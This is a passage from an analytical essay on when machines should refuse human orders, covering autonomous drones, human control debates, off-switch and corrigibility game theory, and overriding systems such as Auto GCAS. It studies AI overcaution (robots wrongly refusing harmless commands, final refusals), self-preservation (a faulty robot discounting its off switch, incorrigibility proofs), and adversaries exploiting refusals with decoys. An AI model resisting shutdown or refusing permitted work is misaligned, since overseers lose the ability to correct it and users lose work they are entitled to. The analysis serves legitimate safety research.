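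Holland Michel argues that preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. To comply, a person has to intend to follow the law and act on that intention. If an officer orders an unlawful strike on a block of flats and the drone refuses, the result is lawful, but the officer hasn't complied with the law. This distinction seems right, since nobody would praise a driver for keeping to the speed limit in a car that cannot exceed it.

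Holland Michel also argues, more strongly, that a person whom the machine would stop from breaking the law can no longer choose to follow it. On this view, the person is neither complying nor violating but doing "some third thing", and the loss of choice grows as the weapon's refusals match the law more closely. This matters in practice because the accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully assume that a person can comply.

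An example from John Locke helps test the stronger claim. A man stays in a locked room because he enjoys the company of someone there. He is not free to leave, but he stays willingly. An officer who orders only lawful strikes is in the same position. The drone would block an unlawful order, but the officer follows the law by choice. Holland Michel has therefore shown that the officer loses a freedom, but not that the officer can no longer comply. The lost freedom is the freedom to commit a war crime, which is much less worth protecting than Orwell's freedom to hold fire.

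The objection is also weaker if the person can reverse the refusal. Under the passive refusal in Grimal and Pollard's robot rules of engagement, the machine explains the problem and the officer decides what to do next. An officer who learns that there are civilians upstairs is better able to comply.

A more practical worry remains, which is that officers who expect the drone to catch unlawful orders may stop checking their own, leaving no one to catch the drone's mistakes. Researchers could test this claim about behavior, whereas Holland Michel's argument would hold even if officers checked as carefully as ever.

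### How an enemy could provoke refusals

A commander can object that nobody can plan an operation around a weapon that may refuse to attack. Suppose a company has to cross a bridge while drones attack a machine-gun post on the far bank. If the drones refuse, the soldiers will already be on the bridge, exposed to machine-gun fire. Even if this happens in only one operation in fifty, the commander can't predict which one, and so has to keep other weapons in reserve every time.

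Refusals are a greater problem in war because an enemy can exploit them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists a thinking adversary among the factors that set military robots apart from other robots. The paper is mainly concerned with attacks on radio links and command systems, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. Nobody at a pedestrian crossing is trying to fool the guide robot, but an enemy who notices that drones hold fire near civilians can move families into a machine-gun post, put dummies in civilian clothes around it, or paint a red cross on an ammunition truck.

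Real civilians used as shields pose the same problem for soldiers as for machines. The law forbids using them this way, but the attacker must still count them when judging whether the harm would be excessive. If it would be, a soldier must hold fire too. An enemy can exploit this rule, and commanders already face that risk whenever their troops obey the law. An enemy can also exploit mercy. If it had known that Orwell would not shoot a half-dressed man, it could have sent its messengers out half-dressed.

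Fakes are more of a problem. Soldiers fall for them too, but different soldiers notice different things. Suppose a dummy fools any given observer half the time. If twelve soldiers judged it independently, the chance that it would fool all of them would be (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Twelve drones with the same software and the same view would probably all reach the same judgment, so the chance that it would fool all of them would be close to one in two. Real soldiers share reports and follow one another's lead, which makes the difference smaller. But a trick that works on one drone will also work on the next, until someone notices and changes the software.

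The commander also wants to predict when the drone will refuse without the enemy being able to do so. These aims conflict because predictable refusals let both sides plan for them. Keeping the rules secret helps only until the enemy has watched enough attacks to guess them.

A weapon that always obeys would not necessarily be safer from manipulation, because an enemy could lure it into killing civilians, which might serve the enemy better than a missed strike. A more limited remedy is to let the officer override a refusal. If the drone refuses to strike a truck and reports a red cross on it, an officer who has seen soldiers loading shells into the truck can order the strike anyway. This works as long as the radio link does. If the enemy jams the link, the drone has to follow a default chosen beforehand, and the enemy can exploit that default whether it is to strike or to hold fire. The commander's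 argument is therefore a good reason to let officers override refusals, but a weaker reason to build weapons that never refuse.

### Soldiers as they are

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with soldiers who do not exist. His paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* describes this imaginary soldier as someone who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably acts on their decisions. Decades of psychological research have found that biases, bodily limits and emotions distort people's decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the law better than soldiers ever have.

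Heller also thinks the critics misdescribe autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so a person made the decision to kill earlier, and the weapon does not decide as a soldier does. Heller argues that compassion is irrelevant to complying with the law, that it can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones, and that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good.

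Shany and Shereshevsky can accept much of this, because they already assume that the machines comply better. Orwell's mercy went beyond what the law required, so their case doesn't depend on compassion improving compliance. But a form of Heller's charge still applies, because an army that keeps a person at the trigger for the sake of mercy also keeps that person's anger, and some of these people will shoot civilians. Weighing the mercy against the harm would require knowing how often soldiers spare lawful targets and how often they attack unlawful ones. Walzer tells of five men who held fire, which shows that soldiers sometimes do this but not how often.

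The people in the building would also have reason to be impatient with arguments about agency, since a machine's refusal would save them just as well as the officer reconsidering the order. Holland Michel accepts that the consequences might be indistinguishable, and Shany and Shereshevsky's first caveat allows for this too. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace research organisation, goes further, arguing in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that responsibly designed autonomous weapons can improve the ethical use of force and that attempts to ban them are counterproductive.

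A person could decide whether to attack, with a machine able to block the attack if it is unlawful. This would keep much of what each side values. Orwell could still spare the runner, and an enraged officer could not destroy the flats. But a person would have to approve each attack, which takes time and a working radio link. Anyone who wants autonomous weapons for their speed would find this unacceptable, and the commander would still have to cope with the machine wrongly blocking lawful attacks.

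Heller finds a different objection the most persuasive, that democratic governments may find it easier to go to war if machines reduce casualties. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so this is really an objection to modern warfare.

### Meaningful human control

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 civil-society groups, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control". That phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Heller notes that 70 states, including the United States and Britain, joined a statement on autonomous weapons in 2022 but disagreed about what such control involves.

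Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier surveys to list four elements that most definitions share:

1. **Informed operators:** people have the training and experience to make good decisions about the weapon, and it gives them clear and reliable information.
2. **Power to intervene:** a person can change the weapon's settings, switch it off or stop it attacking a particular target, and has enough time to understand the situation first.
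3. **Reliability:** thorough design and testing make the weapon's behaviour predictable.
4. **Accountability:** a system for holding people responsible covers the weapon from its design to its retirement.

For the drone, this means the officer knows what its cameras can and cannot show, sees the building in time to call off the strike, and can expect the drone to stop when told. Shany and Shereshevsky use a narrower definition that focuses on the second element. It requires that a person be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack, so a careful decision to launch the weapon is not enough.

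The second element is mostly a power to stop an attack, and does not clearly include a power to make a weapon fire after it has refused. A drone that asked an officer to approve every strike and also refused unlawful ones could therefore satisfy all four elements, as long as its refusals were reliable. Meaningful human control is a strong reason to leave attack to people, but the case for leaving restraint to them as well needs a further argument, such as Holland Michel's or the commander's.

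Human control can also be merely formal. Critics of software that recommends targets worry that the people who approve its recommendations defer to it too readily. Shany and Shereshevsky still see an important difference between such software and an autonomous weapon, because a person can reject the software's recommendations.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take the idea from mission command, a leadership philosophy that began in the Prussian Army about 150 years ago and that NATO has adopted. The commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and the acceptable risk. Subordinates decide how to carry it out, and may depart from the plan if this serves the purpose. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines authority in the same way.

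Meaningful human control and meaningful human command differ mainly in what a person does once the operation has begun. Under control, an operator watches what the weapon does and can step in, while under command, the weapon makes its own decisions within limits the commander has already set. Hepworth and colleagues give two practical reasons for moving from control to command. An enemy can jam the link that an operator needs, and waiting for an operator wastes the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. They also find it paradoxical to build an autonomous weapon and then restrict its autonomy so that someone can control it.

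Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a different scheme, in which commanders write directives in advance, much as patients write down which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

Supporters of letting weapons refuse orders can cite mission command in reply to a commander who wants a fully reliable weapon. Commanders who lead this way already accept that subordinates will sometimes depart from an instruction. If a lieutenant finds that a target is full of civilians and holds fire because the strike would defeat the purpose of the operation, the commander may well be grateful. A drone that did the same would show what the doctrine calls disciplined initiative.

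But mission command depends on trust, and Hepworth and colleagues doubt that a commander and a machine can trust each other. The commander can have confidence in the machine's behaviour, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. They also warn that a machine is more likely to misinterpret the commander's intent or exceed its limits as its surroundings become more complex. A proposal to give machines more decisions therefore needs better evidence about how well they make them.

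Shany and Shereshevsky think meaningful human command would give up what they want to protect. If nobody can intervene during the attack, nobody can notice the trousers and hold fire. The commander could build mercy into the limits, for example by telling the weapon to spare anyone who is unarmed and running away, but the commander would still be making that decision in advance.

### American policy and the drones in Ukraine

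The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023 and had apparently not revised again by early December 2026. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. If a weapon cannot keep an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or get its operator's input before continuing. This is a narrow form of built-in restraint.

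A weapon can count as autonomous under the directive even if an operator is watching and can override it. Shany and Shereshevsky would say such a weapon is under meaningful human control. So people who disagree about whether "autonomous weapons" are acceptable may be talking about two different things. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what the term means.

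The Pentagon is meanwhile expanding its use of such systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The same confusion about terms affects reports that autonomous weapons have killed people in Ukraine. Heller wrote in 2023 that both sides had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. Russia's Lancet drone circles an area and then attacks a preselected target without human intervention. Ukraine's Punisher can also attack without intervention when it works with a smaller reconnaissance drone. But people normally supervise both, and Heller says it is unclear whether either side has used them fully autonomously. The Lancet's attacks also may not meet the usual definition if a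 person, rather than the drone, selected the target. It is therefore uncertain whether either drone has killed anyone while unsupervised.

Hepworth and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon that any military had successfully deployed. But *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) describes the weapons as "already a reality" and warns that their users probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. If that is right, the users cannot choose to spare anyone in particular, which is what Shany and Shereshevsky fear.

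### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States had a chance to start work on a treaty in November 2026, at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons works under this convention. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Most governments replied that the existing laws of war were not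 designed for automated targeting.

States at the conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. States will not decide whether the instrument will be binding until the group has finished the draft.

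This is a small advance on the group's 2023 mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The group may now write the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was much less satisfied. In August, it had welcomed the expert group's draft for showing where states were converging, and during the conference its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the new mandate as diluted. The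 expert group now has two years to produce a text. Because it works by consensus, the states that blocked negotiations in Geneva can also block a binding result.

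## When refusal prevents more harm than obedience

A robot's refusals can do more good than harm even if its judgement is no better than the person's, though people on all sides of these debates make assumptions about whose judgement is better. The result depends on how much harm the refusals prevent and how much useful work they block, and formal models can compare the two. These models show which facts about a robot a designer would need, though not how reliable any actual robot is.

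### Three policies for one robot

Suppose that carrying out a harmless command is worth 1 to the user, carrying out a harmful one is worth -20, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that the robot refuses 95% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, but Nakao and Takemoto's simulated hospital attendants refused harmless commands at a similar average rate (11.9%).

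The designer can make the robot always obey, make its refusals final, or let the user override them. Slavkovik and colleagues generally want the user to be able to override. In that case, the robot gives its reason for refusing and the user decides whether to insist. Suppose she insists on 95% of the harmless commands it refused and 20% of the harmful ones.

If *q* is the share of commands that are harmful, the average value of a command is:

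- **Obedience:** (1 − *q*) − 20*q*. Every harmless command gains 1 and every harmful one loses 20.
- **Final refusal:** 0.9(1 − *q*) − *q*. The robot carries out 90% of harmless commands. It also carries out the 5% of harmful ones that it misses, which costs 0.05 × 20 = 1.
- **Overridable refusal:** 0.995(1 − *q*) − 4.8*q*. By insisting, the user raises the share of harmless commands that the robot carries out to 99.5%. She also raises the share of harmful ones from 5% to 24%, which costs 0.24 × 20 = 4.8.

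| Share of commands that are harmful | Obedience | Overridable refusal | Final refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **0.998** | 0.994 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.790 | **0.937** | 0.881 |
| 5% | −0.050 | 0.705 | **0.805** |

Obedience is best only if fewer than about 0.03% of commands (one in 3,000) are harmful. From there up to about 2.4% (one in 41), it is best for the robot to refuse but let the user override it. Above that, refusal should be final, because the harm the user does by overriding correct refusals outweighs the benefit of overriding mistaken ones.

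Now suppose that 1% of commands are harmful and the user gives 10,000 commands. The robot refuses 990 of the 9,900 harmless commands and 95 of the 100 harmful ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistaken. A user who kept a log would probably conclude that the robot's judgement was terrible. Yet both kinds of refusal do better than obedience, because preventing one harm makes up for blocking 20 harmless commands. Final refusal beats obedience as long as more than one in 21 of the refused commands is harmful.

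The thresholds depend on how often the user insists on a refused command and how much harm the command could do. If she insisted on half of the rightly refused commands instead of a fifth, final refusal would be best from about 1% upwards. If she insisted on only 5% of them, overridable refusal would remain better up to about 9%. If the harm from a command were set at 200, as it might be if the command could break a hip, final refusal would be best from about 0.25%.

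These calculations also omit the burden that the conversation after a refusal places on the user. When harmful commands are rare, even a small burden changes which policy is better. If 0.1% of commands are harmful, overridable refusal is no longer better than obedience once the burden of each refusal reaches about a tenth of the value of a harmless command.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

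The worked example gives the robot fixed error rates and the user fixed habits. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, by Benedikt Hornig and Reuth Mirsky, instead models a guide that makes no mistakes and a handler who takes the guide's responses into account when planning. The handler, or leader, proposes an action, and the guide, or follower, obeys or disobeys. If the guide disobeys, nothing changes and the handler proposes again.

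Every action reaches the goal, harms the leader, or does neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader can recognize actions that reach the goal, but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones that miss the goal.

The leader gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower gets 1 for disobeying a harmful action, and −1 for obeying a harmful action or disobeying a harmless one. The follower gets nothing for reaching the goal.

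When the game has only one step, the follower moves last and does best by disobeying harmful actions and obeying all others. (One sentence of the paper describes it as disobeying harmless actions that don't reach the goal, but it would lose a point each time, and the formula in the same sentence has it obey.) The leader can predict the follower's choice. If an action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys, so the leader gets 1 and the follower 0. If no action reaches the goal, the leader gets 0 whatever they propose, because the follower blocks anything harmful.

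This fits the crossing less well than it seems to. A blind pedestrian says "go" because they mistake a harmful action for one that will take them to the far kerb. The game rules out this mistake. When the goal is one step away, the leader picks an action that reaches it, so the follower never needs to disobey.

With more steps, the players can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. For example, a guide and its handler might be on a traffic island between two roads that are always too busy to cross. The handler can walk up and down the island, but the guide prevents harm by refusing every attempt to leave it, so the handler never gets home.

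The follower prefers to be in a safety trap because it gains a point each time it blocks a harmful action. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid the trap by persistently proposing actions that lead to the goal, since the follower loses a point whenever it refuses one. If both play optimally, they reach the goal in finite time, provided it is reachable. A designer could also remove the follower's incentive to stay in the trap by giving it no points for blocking harm. The follower would still block harmful actions, because it would lose a point for letting one through.

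Traps are more dangerous if the follower can make mistakes, as Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge. Suppose the follower misses 5% of harmful actions, independently each time, and the handler keeps trying to leave the island. By the fourteenth attempt, it has more likely than not let the handler walk into traffic at least once. A real guide in this position should tell the handler that it is stuck and call for help.

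### The off-switch game

Hornig and Mirsky's follower always has the last word. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to leave the last word to a person. Their robot wants only what is good for the person, but it is unsure how much a particular action would be worth to them. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives the person the action's value, *U*.
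- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person, who knows *U*, then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The game also applies to refusals if the robot's action is to "keep refusing". In that case, a robot that acts at once makes its refusal final, while one that waits makes a refusal that can be overridden.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the main result with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

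Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking first is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better if the action might turn out either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident robot, but the advantage can be tiny. If the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth shows that if Alice's answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answer might mislead him because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

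For people who sometimes choose wrongly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an inequality that shows when waiting pays. They assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, reduce the condition to a very simple form:

|μ| < σ² / 2β

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs (how unsure it is), and β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 0 the person is always right, and as β grows their choices approach coin flips. If σ is 10 and β is 5, the limit is 10, so the robot should wait if it expects the action to be worth 8 but act at once if it expects 12. If β doubles to 10, the limit falls to 5, and the robot should act at once even if it expects 8.

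Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car can determine what to do and the toddler cannot. They add that this reasoning "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability". Ratzka also distinguishes needing help from being unable to judge.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption about bell curves. A robot that would otherwise act should wait for a person's decision if the harm the person would stop is greater than the benefit they would mistakenly block. The same rule applies to the worked example. When 1% of commands are harmful, 91% of refusals are mistaken, and the user reverses 95% of those, for an average gain of 0.87 per refusal. The other 9% are correct, but she wrongly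 reverses a fifth of them, and each reversal does 20 units of harm, for an average loss of 0.35 per refusal. Because the gain is larger than the loss, she should have the power to override.

Designers should not just make robots very unsure of themselves, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household assistant that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would ask so often that nobody would want it.

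### What happens when the robot misunderstands its user

In the off-switch game, the person responds to the robot's proposals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the more familiar arrangement in which the person gives orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then takes the action that best fits its estimate, whether or not it was ordered. The paper defines the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it achieves compared with following every order.

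If its model of the person is correct, a robot that can refuse orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the best robot would follow every order anyway, which happens only if the person never makes mistakes. A robot that always obeys can't do better than its orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more a robot that can refuse can eventually gain, though it learns more slowly because mistaken orders are poorer evidence of what the person wants.

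The result changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a wheelchair's model covers only the length and smoothness of a route, and its user orders it to take a longer, bumpier path because she wants to pass a friend's house. That path scores worse however the chair weighs length against smoothness, so the chair will treat her order as a mistake every time. The robot that refused to fetch Mohammed's bag had a similar problem, because its list of things that might relax him did not include a phone.

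In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what users care about should therefore err toward including too many features.

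Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If it often finds no explanation, it goes on obeying. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features did better with this method, and the others did no worse in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

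These results count against refusing a command based on a guess about what the user wants, but they count much less against a guide refusing a command because it has seen a car.

### A faulty robot and its off switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more serious problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows. Carey imagines that one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so that it counts a certain large loss as a large gain. In 5% of games this leads to a loss of 50, which averages 2.5 per game. Since the most anyone can gain is 2, the person loses on average whatever they do.

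An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. The faulty robot is sure that its plan is good, so it concludes that the person pressed the switch by mistake. If the engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can gain 0.9 on average. But even this fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no agent maximizing a single reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. It proposes giving the agent several separate goals in strict order, so that safety always comes before the task.

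A robot that refuses commands should therefore have an override that does not pass through the software that produced the refusal. If a wheelchair wrongly classifies every ramp as a cliff, its user needs a control that works however high the software's confidence in that classification. The drawback is that the control also works when the user is mistaken, and for anyone else who gets hold of it.

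### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but many refusals happen because the robot knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version she has. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old-style code at once, which can do little damage, and asks only about new code, which could crash an old computer, the average payoff is 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by not asking every time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

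Garber and colleagues also prove that one side can make the decision alone without any loss if it knows everything relevant that the other knows, or if the other can tell it everything the other has observed. This supports letting users override a robot that can explain itself fully. If there is time, a guide that can say "car from the left, three seconds away" gives its handler everything they need to decide. The drone and the officer are in a harder position, because neither may be able to pass on all they know. In some games, giving the person more information, though still not all of it, makes it best for the robot to defer less often.

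An explanation helps only if the person takes it seriously. In the main example of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is faulty. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab. She would stop the robot only if she thought the chance of a fault was above about 34%.

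If she sees the robot's requests for approval as routine, another request will not change her mind. Asking also has a downside, so the robot does not ask, and the stack will probably fall. But if they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she knows from the request that something is wrong and stops the grab. Without that understanding, she could still learn from experience, but only after stacks had fallen.

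False refusals can destroy this kind of understanding. In the worked example, where 1% of commands are harmful, a refusal without a reason raises the chance that a command is harmful to only about 9%. Insisting would still lose 0.84 on average, but a user who has just seen ten mistaken refusals in a row may still think it worthwhile.

### Third parties, the value of choosing, and enemies

The worked example and the games either put all the harm on the user or treat everyone's interests as one. If a wheelchair might hit a child, the user may insist more readily because she won't be hurt herself. If her rate of insisting on harmful commands rose from 20% to 50%, final refusal would become the best policy at about 1% instead of 2.4%. In the drone case, someone would also have to choose a number for how much civilians' lives count relative to those of the soldiers who need the strike, because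 the models cannot derive it.

The models also value choices only by their results. They could include a penalty for denying the user the last word. If 5% of commands are harmful, final refusal scores 0.10 higher per command than overridable refusal. A penalty of 0.7 for each final refusal, whether or not the robot was right, would erase that lead. Some people would put a higher value than that on staying in charge of their own wheelchair. Others, like Feinberg, would reject the calculation altogether, because they do not think prevented harm can outweigh the right to take risks.

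Finally, most of these models assume that nobody is trying to cause harm. A prankster can strengthen the case for refusal by raising the share of harmful commands a household robot receives, while an enemy in war can weaken it by raising the rate of false refusals. In the worked example, final refusal prevents more harm than obedience once 0.5% of commands are harmful. If the enemy uses decoys to make a weapon refuse half of its lawful orders, this threshold rises to about 2.6%. A designer who relies on error rates measured in peacetime could easily choose the wrong policy.

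### What to measure for a given robot

To choose between obedience, overridable refusal and final refusal for a particular robot, its designers would need four kinds of measurement:

- **How often commands are harmful in ordinary use.** Rare harms need a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the share is below the worked example's threshold for obedience, they would need about 9,000 commands without a single harmful one.
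- **How often the robot refuses harmful and harmless commands.** A test should use the commands and surroundings the robot will actually meet. If half of the test commands are harmful, most refusals may look right even though most would be wrong in daily life.
- **How often users insist after hearing the reason.** Researchers need separate rates for right and wrong refusals, and should measure them again after months of use, when users may have started to insist out of habit.
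- **What each error costs, and whom.** This includes the delay from a refusal that the user overrides.

Final refusals make some of these measurements difficult. If a robot will not cross a road, nobody finds out whether the crossing was safe. Designers could first run the refusal software silently, so that the robot still obeys its user but records which commands it would have refused. This would give them the rate of false refusals without inconveniencing anyone. They should test the most dangerous commands in simulation, because the robot would still carry them out in this silent mode.

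## What happened when machines and people overrode each other

Tests can estimate how often a robot misjudges a command, but only years of ordinary use show how much harm its mistakes cause. The longest record comes from aircraft and cars that override their pilots and drivers, and from weapons whose crews had to decide whether to trust a computer.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The pilot may be distracted, disoriented, or unconscious from a hard turn. Since late 2014, many US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment before a predicted collision,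 it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

Earlier systems only gave warnings, which do not help an unconscious pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the design principles of Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to open-source versions of the software, explains what this order means in practice. If the system cannot verify its orientation sensors, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground. If it cannot be sure that a crash is imminent, it does nothing. The designers accepted some missed interventions to keep false ones rare.

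Test pilots helped decide when the system should act. They flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated how anxious they had been. From this, the engineers learned how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The system can act between that moment and the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

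Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, but during a recovery they have less control than they first asked for. The test team originally let them override it at any time with the stick. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog as saying that a 0.3-second override could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can deliberately cancel the recovery by hitting a switch on the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, but a confused twitch won't cancel it. In *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, asks that pilots be able to disengage such systems instantly and keep ultimate authority, and this arrangement comes close to that.

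Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the same number of F-16s and adds three F-22s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. In two cases that Popular Science reports, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet while the pilots were unconscious. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish it. It is hard to believe that all of the pilots would have woken in time without the system, though some might have. None of these sources reports how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

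Small civilian aircraft may be harder to protect in this way. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report on 53 test flights of an experimental version. The system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and produced few false alarms, but the tests exposed critical software deficiencies. LeClair and colleagues warn that civilian pilots often ignore or disable systems that produce too many false alarms.

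### A mid-air collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a different system, which detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The system told the Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller was telling them to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, as their own system instructed, and the jets collided, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

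The two systems had coordinated their instructions, which the controller did not know. The people had the final say, although the machines had better information. The Russian crew also had to choose between two conflicting instructions within seconds, and the rules did not make clear enough which took priority.

Überlingen was an extreme case of a common problem. *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, finds that pilots often do not follow these instructions exactly as expected, which makes the system less effective. The report proposes letting the autopilot carry them out.

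### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking has a much larger record. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that the braking systems reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest. Its follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that they reduced crashes causing moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. Braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced those crashes by only 8.5%.

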